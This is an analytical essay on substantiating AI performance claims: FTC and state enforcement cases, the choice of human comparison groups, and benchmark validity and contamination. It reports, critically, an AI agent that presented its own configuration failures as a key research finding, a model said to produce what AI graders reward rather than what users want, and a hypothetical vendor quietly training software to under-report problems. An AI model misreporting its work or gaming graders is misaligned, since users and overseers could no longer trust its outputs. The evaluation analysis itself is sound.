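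Evolv's promises to detect weapons and to ignore harmless items conflict, because a more sensitive scanner finds more knives but also stops more pupils carrying laptops. A company can make either its detection rate or its false alarm rate look good by changing the sensitivity, so a fair test has to include both rates at the setting customers use. Contract review software has the same trade-off. If it marks every clause as risky, it will never miss a bad one, but it won't help anyone tell which clauses are bad.

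The settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting how well its scanners perform and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts, but Evolv paid nothing. The company said the dispute was about its past marketing, not whether its system worked. Schools that bought scanners because of that marketing would have reason to care about both.

IntelliVision advertised that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and credited this partly to training on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company lacked the evidence to support this claim and had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, along with generated variants of those images. Even training on millions of faces would not have shown that the software was unbiased. Showing that requires measuring how often the software makes mistakes with each group.

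When the FTC settled with IntelliVision, Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the agency's chair, supported the case but warned against assuming that every statistical difference between groups amounts to bias. He reasoned that because IntelliVision could have defined "bias" but did not, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation that consumers might give the word. By the same reasoning, a seller that advertises "human-level" performance without saying which humans it means may have to prove the claim for every group that customers could reasonably have in mind.

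The FTC later finalised the IntelliVision order, which bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing. IntelliVision must also document that testing, including the number of people in the images.

### Pieces Technologies

Texas brought the case most relevant to rare, severe errors. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data for this purpose. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement an AI has made up.

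The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that these figures were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its rate accurately. The parties settled in September 2024 with no payment.

The rate depends on definitions. If "severe" means a fabricated statement that kills a patient, almost any product will have a very low rate. If it includes a wrong drug dose that a nurse notices and corrects, the rate could be many times higher. It also depends on whether the company counts summaries, sentences or individual facts, and whether it counts errors before or after a person corrects them. Even with good definitions, Pieces would have needed to check several hundred thousand summaries to establish such a low rate.

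The settlement addressed this problem by requiring Pieces either to explain in its marketing what any such measure means and how the company calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor to substantiate the figures. Pieces also had to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. Texas required more explanation than the FTC had required of DoNotPay, but for five years rather than 20. A hospital that receives the definition can judge whether "severe" covers the errors it worries about, but it has to trust the company's count unless someone audits it.

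### Air AI

Air AI advertised that its software could hold long phone conversations and take over the work of human sales and customer-service staff, which is a claim about a whole job. The FTC alleged that the company made unsupported claims about how its products performed.

DiResta (2026) reported in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC also accused Air AI of falsely telling entrepreneurs they were likely to earn substantial income, and of misrepresenting its refund guarantees. The proposed order would impose an $18 million judgment and bar Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities. Those terms mostly address the promises of income and refunds, so the $18 million is a poor guide to what a company might pay for exaggerating its AI's ability to replace workers. DoNotPay's $193,000 is a closer comparison.

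### The recurring faults

The companies' evidence fell short in different ways, and the seller of the contract reviewer could repeat any of them.

| Fault | Case | The same mistake in contract review |
|---|---|---|
| No test | DoNotPay | Advertising "as well as a lawyer" without comparing the software with any lawyers |
| Test or training narrower than the claim | Workado | Testing confidentiality agreements and selling reviews of leases |
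| Only one kind of error counted | Evolv | Reporting how many bad clauses the software finds, but not how many harmless ones it flags |
| Wrong kind of evidence | IntelliVision | Citing the million contracts in the training data as proof of accuracy |
| Undefined measure | Pieces | Advertising "almost no serious errors" without defining "serious" |

Most of these companies were easy to challenge because they had no test to show an investigator. None of the five is known to have carefully compared its product with skilled people, so the cases offer little guidance on how good such a comparison must be. A seller that tested its software against 30 experienced lawyers on real leases and then advertised a slightly broader result would be in a much stronger position than any of them.

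### How much weight the cases carry

A consent order binds only the company that signs it and connected parties, such as its officers and agents. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law before it issues a complaint, and a settlement leaves the allegations untested at trial. A company may also settle because fighting would cost more. For a business the size of DoNotPay, $193,000 could easily be less than the legal fees.

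Congress allowed the FTC to seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency has already found unlawful in a case against someone else, but not if that case ended in a consent order, as DoNotPay's did. The FTC therefore cannot fine the seller of the contract reviewer merely for repeating DoNotPay's conduct. It would have to bring a separate case and prove that the seller's claim was deceptive.

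The orders can also require more of a company than the law requires of others. DoNotPay's settlement requires it to keep contrary tests for five years, but the FTC Act imposes no such general rule. Any seller would still be unwise to discard an unfavourable test, because doing so would look very bad in an investigation.

The cases are still a useful guide to how the FTC thinks. In comments to the agency, Sayyed (2026) cited DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado as consistent with decades of practice in applying deception law to new technologies. Courts have yet to test how the reasonable-basis rule applies to a disputed claim that an AI performs as well as a person.

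### The FTC's position since Rytr

In July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency set aside its order against Rytr on 22 December 2025. The law firm Skadden found that the FTC had reopened and cancelled a final order on its own initiative only once or twice in the previous two decades.

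In its original complaint, the FTC alleged that Rytr's tool wrote reviews that often contained specific details unrelated to what the user had entered, and that users could post thousands of them. It argued that Rytr gave people the means to deceive others and that offering the service was itself unfair. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for writing reviews.

Ferguson had dissented, arguing that the government should not treat a tool as illegal just because someone might use it for fraud. The FTC adopted his reasoning when it cancelled the order. It noted that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing or had reason to know that its users would break the law. One can still object that a tool that invents details about a product is likely to produce false reviews even for honest users.

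Ferguson opposed the Rytr order but voted for the DoNotPay order, which concerned false claims about a tool and which the FTC approved 5-0. When the FTC set aside the Rytr order, it said it would continue to hold companies accountable for deceiving consumers about what their generative AI can do.

Lawyers disagree about how active the FTC has been since then. Skadden wrote in February 2026 that the agency had "largely ceased" bringing cases over the capabilities of AI products. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, argued that enforcement against misleading AI claims "has not softened" and counted more than a dozen such cases begun in 2025.

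Part of the disagreement is over the word "capabilities". Skadden used it to mean what a product can do, as in Rytr's case, and agreed that the FTC still pursues false statements about those capabilities. The larger problem is that Fleischaker's total covers all "AI washing", meaning exaggerated or invented claims about AI. Many of the recent cases involve promises of easy income. FBA Machine, for example, allegedly took more than $15 million from people by guaranteeing earnings from online shops that used AI-powered software. Such cases offer little guidance on the evidence needed to compare an AI with a professional.

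Fewer cases concern measured performance. Besides Workado, Skadden cited accessiBe, which agreed in April 2025 to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tools could make websites comply with accessibility guidelines. The Cox Media Group case, finalised in August 2026, concerned a more basic falsehood. According to DiResta, the FTC alleged that the "Active Listening" service did not listen to anyone and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup. The FTC has clearly kept pursuing deception, but it has shown less interest in the harder question of whether a product that works is as good as its seller claims.

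Fleischaker also observed that many recent cases concern claims made to other businesses, and that the same standards apply to them. Those standards therefore cover the contract reviewer's seller even though its customers are cafés and shops. The seller could also be liable for sales material it gives to resellers.

### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to propose a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems away from objective and accurate answers. President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how federal law affects state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs". At the end of August, the official record still listed the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026) as proposed.

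According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), the FTC believes that AI companies have told users, openly or by implication, that their systems try to achieve what the user asks. A company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other aim may therefore deceive them. It can avoid this by disclosing the aim, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. Suppose the company selling the contract reviewer finds that customers cancel when they receive long lists of problems, and quietly trains the software to report fewer. Under the FTC's theory, that could be deceptive even if the advertisements never mentioned the length of the list.

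The proposal treats ordinary hallucinations differently. A false answer caused by the limits of the technology does not by itself break the law, but misrepresenting how often such answers occur may. The second point is consistent with the older cases, and Texas had already made a similar allegation against Pieces.

Critics attacked the rest of the FTC's AI policy proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for a digital-rights group in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argued that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth" and urged the FTC to return to protecting consumers. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, objected that the proposal did not identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer and that it ignored Supreme Court decisions protecting speech in new media. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting*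 (2026) argued that the FTC had misunderstood how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

The objection about accuracy is strong for open-ended questions. A request to summarise a political dispute has many defensible answers, and every developer must make choices about tone, emphasis and safety. Arnold & Porter expected companies to complain that the proposal did not clearly define terms such as "objectivity" and "best output". The FTC could respond that it is policing misleading commercial statements, not opinions, but that response is strongest when a company has made a statement. DoNotPay and Workado had each made a specific promise that could be tested. Under the proposal, the FTC would infer the promise from general marketing and then have to decide what an undistorted answer would have been.

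## Choosing the people the AI is compared with

The FTC's order against DoNotPay did not specify how many lawyers a fair test needs or how experienced they should be, yet those choices can decide the result. Suppose an AI contract reviewer finds 84 of the 100 problems in a set of leases and supplier agreements. Whether that counts as human-level performance depends on which lawyers take the same test.

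| People tested | Problems found | Verdict on the software's 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly qualified lawyers, on average | 70 | Much better |
| Lawyers who regularly advise small businesses, on average | 82 | About equal |
| The best of those lawyers | 92 | Worse |
| Three of those lawyers pooling their findings | 95 | Much worse |

Each row could come from a careful test. But a seller that picks the row after seeing the scores can usually find some group its product beats. The seller should therefore choose the comparison group before the test starts.

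### Expertise

"Expert" is too vague to define a comparison group. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI skills in biology that matter for biosecurity, recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of programming, and the organisers checked their CVs. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of how scientific experiments will turn out, matched each expert to questions in their own subfield. A physicist guessing about a chemistry experiment would have lowered the "expert" score without measuring how well chemists predict. The same problem arises in law, where a licensed criminal defence lawyer may not have read a commercial lease in years.

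Experts are the wrong comparison group for some claims, such as those about ordinary human learning. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, so its organisers recruited 486 members of the public with no special training (*VISTA*, 2026). *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested high-school students, doctoral students and engineers separately, but with only 12 people in each group, one weak performer could noticeably shift an average.

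### Pay, time, tools and practice

The people being compared also need a reason to try hard. In the early 2020s, researchers often called language systems superhuman because they had passed the human score on a popular benchmark. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked into where those human scores came from. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the best systems beat people on six. But the workers who set the human score on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those on several other tasks earned $23.75. The low pay may explain part of the systems' lead. On most tasks, people also answered only a small sample of the questions, in one case 3%, while the systems answered the full set.

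Recent studies still vary widely in how much they pay participants. *ABC-Bench* paid its biologists $200 per task, with a five-hour limit, so they earned at least $40 an hour. *AwarenessBench* paid $70 for a test lasting up to five hours, so a qualified engineer could earn as little as $14 an hour.

Preparation matters because an AI has already been trained on a vast amount of text. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in designing research experiments, paid each of its 24 specialists to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They then worked with the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the AI systems. People may also lose points because the test interface is unfamiliar, which a short practice round would prevent.

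The hardest choice now is whether to let people use AI. *ABC-Bench* banned it and enforced the ban by taking screenshots and comparing people's answers with those of AI models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a study with 424 online workers, participants could use the internet and AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. A study that bans AI measures what people can do unaided, while one that allows it comes closer to measuring what a customer gets from a professional who uses AI every day. But if the professionals simply copy the AI's answers, the study compares one AI with another.

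### The average person, the best person or a panel

The same set of human answers can produce several different scores. Suppose five people each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, their majority vote will be right about 94% of the time. An AI that scores 90% therefore beats the average person but not the majority vote. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, so voting usually helps less than this, but it still raises the score the AI has to beat.

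Declerck and colleagues found that SuperGLUE used both methods. The human score was an average on one task and came from the majority vote of five workers on others, so "human performance" meant different things on the same leaderboard.

*ABC-Bench* used the average expert score, while *TasteVal* had at least two experts attempt each task and kept the best attempt. A "best human" score tends to rise as more people take part, even if none of them is unusually good. ARC-AGI-3 uses roughly the middle result among first-time players who finished a level. Leaving out those who gave up makes the standard harder to meet, because the AI has to match a typical successful player.

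The wording of the claim should determine who the AI is compared with. "As well as a lawyer" suggests a typical competent lawyer, so the average lawyer's performance is a suitable comparison. "Superhuman" implies beating the best people. If a hospital has two radiologists read every scan, a product meant to replace that double reading should be compared with the pair. Even an average needs care, because the average for driving, for example, includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

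### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its GPT-4 model had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put this score at about the 90th percentile of test takers.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, asked which test takers those were. The exam's administrators publish no official percentiles, and OpenAI had cited no source for this one. The figure roughly matched a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with stronger groups.

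| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays alone |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are identical in every row. The last drop comes from simple arithmetic. Out of 100 first-time candidates, about 31 score below the most common pass mark, and about 62 score below GPT-4. So GPT-4 beats 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile.)

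These percentiles are estimates, because the July figure comes from an Illinois exam similar but not identical to the Uniform Bar Exam, and the last two rows assume that scores follow a bell curve. The researchers who ran the original test rejected the lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The exact numbers are therefore open to dispute, but the direction of the change is clear, because a group made up largely of people who have just failed an exam is easier to beat.

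The last row is the most relevant to a claim about matching lawyers, because people who fail the bar exam generally can't practise. Even the people in that row are mostly beginners.

Martínez also showed that preparation affects the AI's score. When the prompt contained little more than the question, GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. With tailored instructions and worked examples it got 79.5%, which would have moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on that part of the exam. If a seller spends weeks tuning its prompts but gives the lawyers in the comparison no practice, the result partly reflects that difference in preparation.

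The markers were another weak point. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had no official training in marking the exam and did not report using a formal marking guide. They compared the essays with sample answers whose scores were unknown. A comparison with people can therefore depend on who judges the work as well as who does it.

### Human parity in machine translation

Both groups mattered in 2018, when Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference in quality scores, which may not establish equality. Bilingual online workers scored individual sentences from 0 to 100.

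Microsoft compared its systems with three sets of human translations. Its best system averaged 69.0 in the combined results. Professionals who had translated from scratch averaged 68.5, people who had corrected Google Translate's output averaged 67.3, and the translations originally supplied with the test averaged 62.1. The system tied with the first set and beat the other two. If Microsoft had used only the original translations, it could have announced that its software beat human translators. Instead, it paid for a stronger human standard and released its data so that others could check the result. Hassan and colleagues also warned that the finding might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

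In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had the same translations evaluated by different judges, two professional translators and three bilingual researchers who worked on language technology. On articles originally written in Chinese, the professionals rated the human versions significantly higher than Microsoft's. The researchers also favoured the human versions, but not significantly. Toral and colleagues suggested that people without translation training overlook subtle errors. Two professionals are a very small sample, although they agreed with each other more often than the researchers did.

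Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only professional judges and varied how much text they saw. When the judges compared isolated sentences for accuracy, they preferred the machine's version 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a difference that was not significant. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%, a significant difference. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine gave it three different names, one beginning with "Twitter". Each name might pass in a single sentence, but the inconsistency would confuse someone reading the whole article.

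So the judges needed to be experts and to see the work as a customer would. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) jointly reassessed the parity finding in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* and concluded that it came from weaknesses in the design of the evaluation. Translation systems have improved greatly since then, so this episode doesn't show how good they are now.

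The Microsoft case shows a gap in the legal standard of "competent and reliable evidence", which relies on a profession's accepted methods. Microsoft had largely followed its field's accepted methods. A company could do the same, satisfy a regulator and still be wrong. The risk is greatest when a field designed its methods for weak systems, whose errors anyone could spot.

### MAI-DxO and the generalist physicians

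Microsoft's more recent claim is about medicine. In October 2026, it published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

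The reference materials are an important improvement. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Nori and colleagues, tested an earlier version of the system against 21 physicians from the United States and Britain. The physicians could not use search engines, AI models or other online medical sources. They averaged 20% accuracy, while the system's best configuration reached 85.5%. Doctors routinely look things up, so the ban made their score a poor guide to how they perform in practice.

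| Study and cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint, journal cases, no outside sources | 85.5% | 20% | 65.5 |
| 2026 study, journal cases, reference materials | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| 2026 study, more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 |

The AI's lead shrank under more realistic conditions but remained large. The reference materials may not explain the whole rise from 20% to 36%, since the two studies may have used doctors of different skill or cases of different difficulty. Even so, a lead that remains in a fairer comparison is much stronger evidence than the original result.

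The journal publishes its cases partly because they are unusual, and the physicians, as generalists, would normally call a specialist for them. The emergency cases are closer to a doctor's normal day, so the result of 80% against 47% is more useful for most patients.

Doctors in ordinary practice, unlike those in the study, can also examine the patient, consult a colleague and see how the symptoms develop overnight. The preprint described MAI-DxO as simulating a panel of five doctors with different roles, such as one who challenges the leading diagnosis. Each physician in the study worked alone. This comparison is fair for a customer choosing between one product and one doctor, because the software's internal arrangement makes no difference to the patient, but it doesn't show how the system would compare with a hospital team. The results support a claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses simulated cases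 more accurately than generalists working alone. To claim that it diagnoses better than doctors in general, Microsoft would also need to test it against specialists in the relevant fields who could consult each other.

### What benchmarks and company reports disclose

Most benchmarks provide no human score. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline. A benchmark that only ranks AI systems doesn't need a human score, but without one it can't show whether the systems match people. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) included a stated human performance level among 46 criteria for a good benchmark.

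Leaving out the human score can make an AI look either more or less capable than it is. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three companies' reports on whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

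Anyone who reuses a published human score should check that the people and the AI took the same version of the test. On one of the six tests, the experts had taken a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for such tests. It covers chemical and biological risks, but its requirements for human baselines would suit almost any field:

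- **People:** how many took part, what qualifications they had and how the company recruited them, including any likely bias, such as taking every expert from one research group.
- **Scores:** the human result, its uncertainty, the reason for using an average or another statistic, and any differences between the human and AI tests.
- **Conditions:** the time allowed and typically spent, the resources available, and what motivated people to do well.

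A company with no human baseline should explain why and give readers another way to interpret the score. STREAM grades how fully a company reports a test, so a well-reported test may still be poor. The seller of the contract reviewer could earn full marks on these items by describing its three newly qualified lawyers in detail.

### The cost of expert baselines

Companies can object that this is too expensive. Specialists charge hundreds of dollars an hour, and some have no time at any price. A start-up that updates its product every month can't hire 30 lawyers each time. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should test how well people and AI work together. They accept that involving people is far slower and more expensive than running a fixed benchmark, so they recommend cheap automated tests for routine development and real participants only for systems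 close to release. They also suggest that researchers share the cost of the facilities.

Human results also stay useful for longer than AI results. If the contracts stay secret, the seller can test each new version of its software on them and compare it with the lawyers' original scores, without paying the lawyers again. It will eventually need new contracts and new lawyers, because law and working methods change.

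A human baseline is sometimes too expensive. McCaslin and colleagues accept expense as a reason for not having one, and ask companies to estimate roughly what it would have cost. That is reasonable for a safety report, because its readers need to know about a model's risks even if nobody has tested people. An advertiser, by contrast, doesn't have to mention lawyers. If it can't afford to test its software against them, it can make a smaller claim, such as that the software finds more of the risky clauses than last year's version did.

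A mid-sized study could have ten small-business lawyers each review five leases. At an hour and a half per lease and $300 an hour, it would cost $22,500. The result would be less precise than a larger study's and would cover only leases, but the seller could advertise it as a result about leases. This narrower claim would be somewhat less persuasive, which is fair, since the comparison with lawyers in general is what made the expensive evidence necessary.

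### Lawyers for the contract reviewer

Without the software, a café owner would probably hire a general business lawyer who handles leases and supplier agreements every month. The seller should therefore recruit lawyers who are licensed where its customers operate, have at least five years' experience and have reviewed, say, 20 small-business contracts in the past year. Newly qualified lawyers would set the standard too low. Partners at large firms who specialise in commercial property would set it higher than the slogan requires, because few café owners would hire them.

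An earlier estimate had three lawyers reviewing each of 100 contracts, at a cost of $135,000. If the same three people did all the work, the result would depend heavily on their individual habits. For the same money, 30 lawyers could review ten contracts each, and every contract would still receive three reviews. A researcher outside the company should recruit them, because the seller has an interest in finding weak lawyers. The researcher should choose the lawyers at random from professional directories and exclude the seller's investors, advisers and customers.

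The lawyers should receive their normal hourly rate and be allowed to spend more than an hour and a half on a long lease. A flat fee per contract would reward them for rushing. They should complete one practice contract to learn how to record their findings, then work with their usual templates and legal databases. Those who normally use AI should be allowed to use any AI except the seller's product, and should record when they do, because the café owner's alternative is a lawyer working today, and many lawyers now use AI. If most of the lawyers in the study rely on it heavily, the seller could add a second group working without it and report both results.

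The main score should be the average across individual lawyers, because the slogan refers to "a lawyer". The seller should also publish the spread. An AI that matches an average of 82 is within 4 points of every lawyer if their scores ranged from 78 to 86, but it is 16 points below the best and 32 above the worst if they ranged from 50 to 98.

Experts who took no part in the reviews should judge them. For example, two experienced commercial lawyers could read each contract in full and decide which clauses are real problems, with a third to settle disagreements. They would then grade all the reviews, retyped in one format so that the lawyers could not easily tell which came from the software.

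This design tests the software alone. If the seller later offers a premium service in which a lawyer checks the AI's report, it will need to test the two together. Good software and a good lawyer may still perform poorly together if the lawyer trusts the report too much to read the lease.

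## Choosing a test that matches the claimed work

Even if the seller of the contract reviewer recruited excellent lawyers, it could still test them on the wrong work. It did this in its original test, which covered only short confidentiality agreements.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits they could not observe directly, such as personality. A practical way to judge a test's construct validity is to ask what a perfect score would leave unproved.

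A test may fail to support a claim about professional work for five common reasons. The tasks may be unlike the job, or the AI may have seen them in training. The grading may miss what clients care about. The inputs may be cleaner than real ones, and the system tested may differ from the one on sale.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in their November 2025 review of language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences and used a keyword search to cut these to 2,189. An AI model screened out most of the unsuitable ones, leaving 522 for 29 experts to check. The experts kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each, covering what the benchmark's designers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions.

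| What the benchmarks did | Share | What a high score may leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% | That the AI can do the whole job |
| Took items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% | That the AI had not seen them before |
| Scored answers at least partly by exact match | 81.3% | That a client would find the work useful |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% | That the score carries over to real use |
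| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% | In the other 46.6%, that it measures the stated ability at all |

Most papers in the review defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. These proportions are approximate because two experts who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also stops at 2024 and excludes tests that companies release without peer review, which launch posts often quote.

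### Tasks unlike the job

A task can resemble the job and still be systematically easier. Bean and colleagues cite the AIME, a mathematics competition on which OpenAI's GPT‑5.2 scored 100%. Contestants may not use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A perfect score doesn't show how well a model would handle the awkward numbers in, say, a lease's formula for raising the rent.

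Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had roughly the same score on it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these and four other models real Epoch tasks and graded the results by hand. Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%, despite their similar index scores. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

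A model can average 82% without passing any task because a piece of work usually has to meet several requirements at once. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten in about 14% of attempts.

An earlier round of the study, in October, used 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explained in *The Epoch Brief* that each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt and no human help.

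*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which GPT‑6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT‑6.2 Astra, had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT‑6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A benchmark in which the model only had to give the result of a finished experiment could not have exposed this mistake.

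Epoch's study is also limited because it covers the work of one small organisation, whose staff graded systems that might one day replace them. Before publishing the October results, Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks that AI can do keeps a test difficult, but it makes the models look less capable than a fair sample of the organisation's work would.

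Another test of professional work ranked the two leading models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT‑6.2 Astra first on a 206-task benchmark from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. They chose 11 fields where they expected the best models to be most valuable, including law and chip design, and deliberately left out real estate. Both rankings can be right about their own tasks, but neither set of tasks is close enough to café leases to support the claims of a seller whose customers mostly upload them.

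An average across fields can also hide a system's weakness in the field that matters. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that GPT‑6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The software engineering score is more relevant to someone who wants an AI to write software.

### Test items seen in training

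Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes a score hard to interpret because the model may be repeating answers it could not have worked out.

Bean and colleagues warned that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. A subtler form occurs when developers keep whichever changes raise a popular benchmark's score, which gradually fits their methods to that benchmark even if no model ever sees the questions. Models did significantly worse on new school mathematics problems than on problems of the same kind from GSM8K, a well-known benchmark.

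Contamination in part of a test can make software look as good as a lawyer when it is worse. Suppose 30 of the seller's 100 test leases are on the web with a lawyer's commentary, and the software finds 95% of the problems in those but only 75% in the rest. If each lease has the same number of problems, its overall score is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 75, or 81%. That looks close to a lawyer's 82%, but the software would find only about 75% of the problems in a café owner's unpublished lease.

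Lawyers know the common lease templates, so a system can fairly be familiar with published leases too. That familiarity becomes a problem when published leases make up a larger share of the test than of customers' uploads. Workado's training data was allegedly too narrow for its claim, and a test drawn from the same narrow material could fail to reveal that.

The usual way to prevent models from training on a test is to keep part of it secret. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, report top scores only on tasks they keep from the public, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Bean and colleagues also recommend putting a distinctive string of text in the test files, which helps developers exclude the files from training and researchers detect them afterwards.

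Testing a system on new material can also help show whether its performance depends on prior knowledge. Epoch tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game released nearly a decade ago and covered extensively by the models' prior knowledge, and then on its sequel, released in 2026. Mantell and Stewart reported that GPT‑6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so we can't tell from these win rates how much prior knowledge helped, but a model that relied only on advice about the original would probably have done badly in the sequel.

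### Grading that misses what clients care about

Exact matching works well for a sum with one right answer. In a review of a café's lease, it might mean checking whether the software lists clause 14.2 as a problem. One reviewer could write "Clause 14.2: unusual repair obligation", while another explains that the café would have to pay for a new roof and suggests asking the landlord to cap the cost. Both would get the mark, but only the second review gives the café's owner enough information to act on.

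Human experts can judge such differences, but they are expensive. Only 13.0% of the benchmarks in the review used human ratings, while 17.1% used another AI model as the judge. AI judges can read thousands of reports cheaply, but a system may learn to get high grades from them without doing better work. One commentator's impression, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that GPT‑6.2 Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. A seller that uses an AI judge should at least check a sample of its grades against those of experienced lawyers.

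Some tests directly check whether a client would accept the work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, and the AI succeeds only if its version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark began. The newer models also had better supporting software, so improvements in the models may not account for the whole increase.

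OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". To support such a claim, a company would need to name the industries and have the people who normally approve such work there judge the outputs. Epoch's November study gives buyers a reason to ask whose standards OpenAI used, but it doesn't refute the heading, because a research group's standards may differ from those of, say, an accounting firm.

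### Inputs cleaner than real ones

Benchmark designers tend to clean up their test material, partly because muddled questions are hard to grade. In real use, a café owner may upload a crooked phone photo of a lease, leave out a schedule it refers to, and forget to mention a plan to install a deep fryer.

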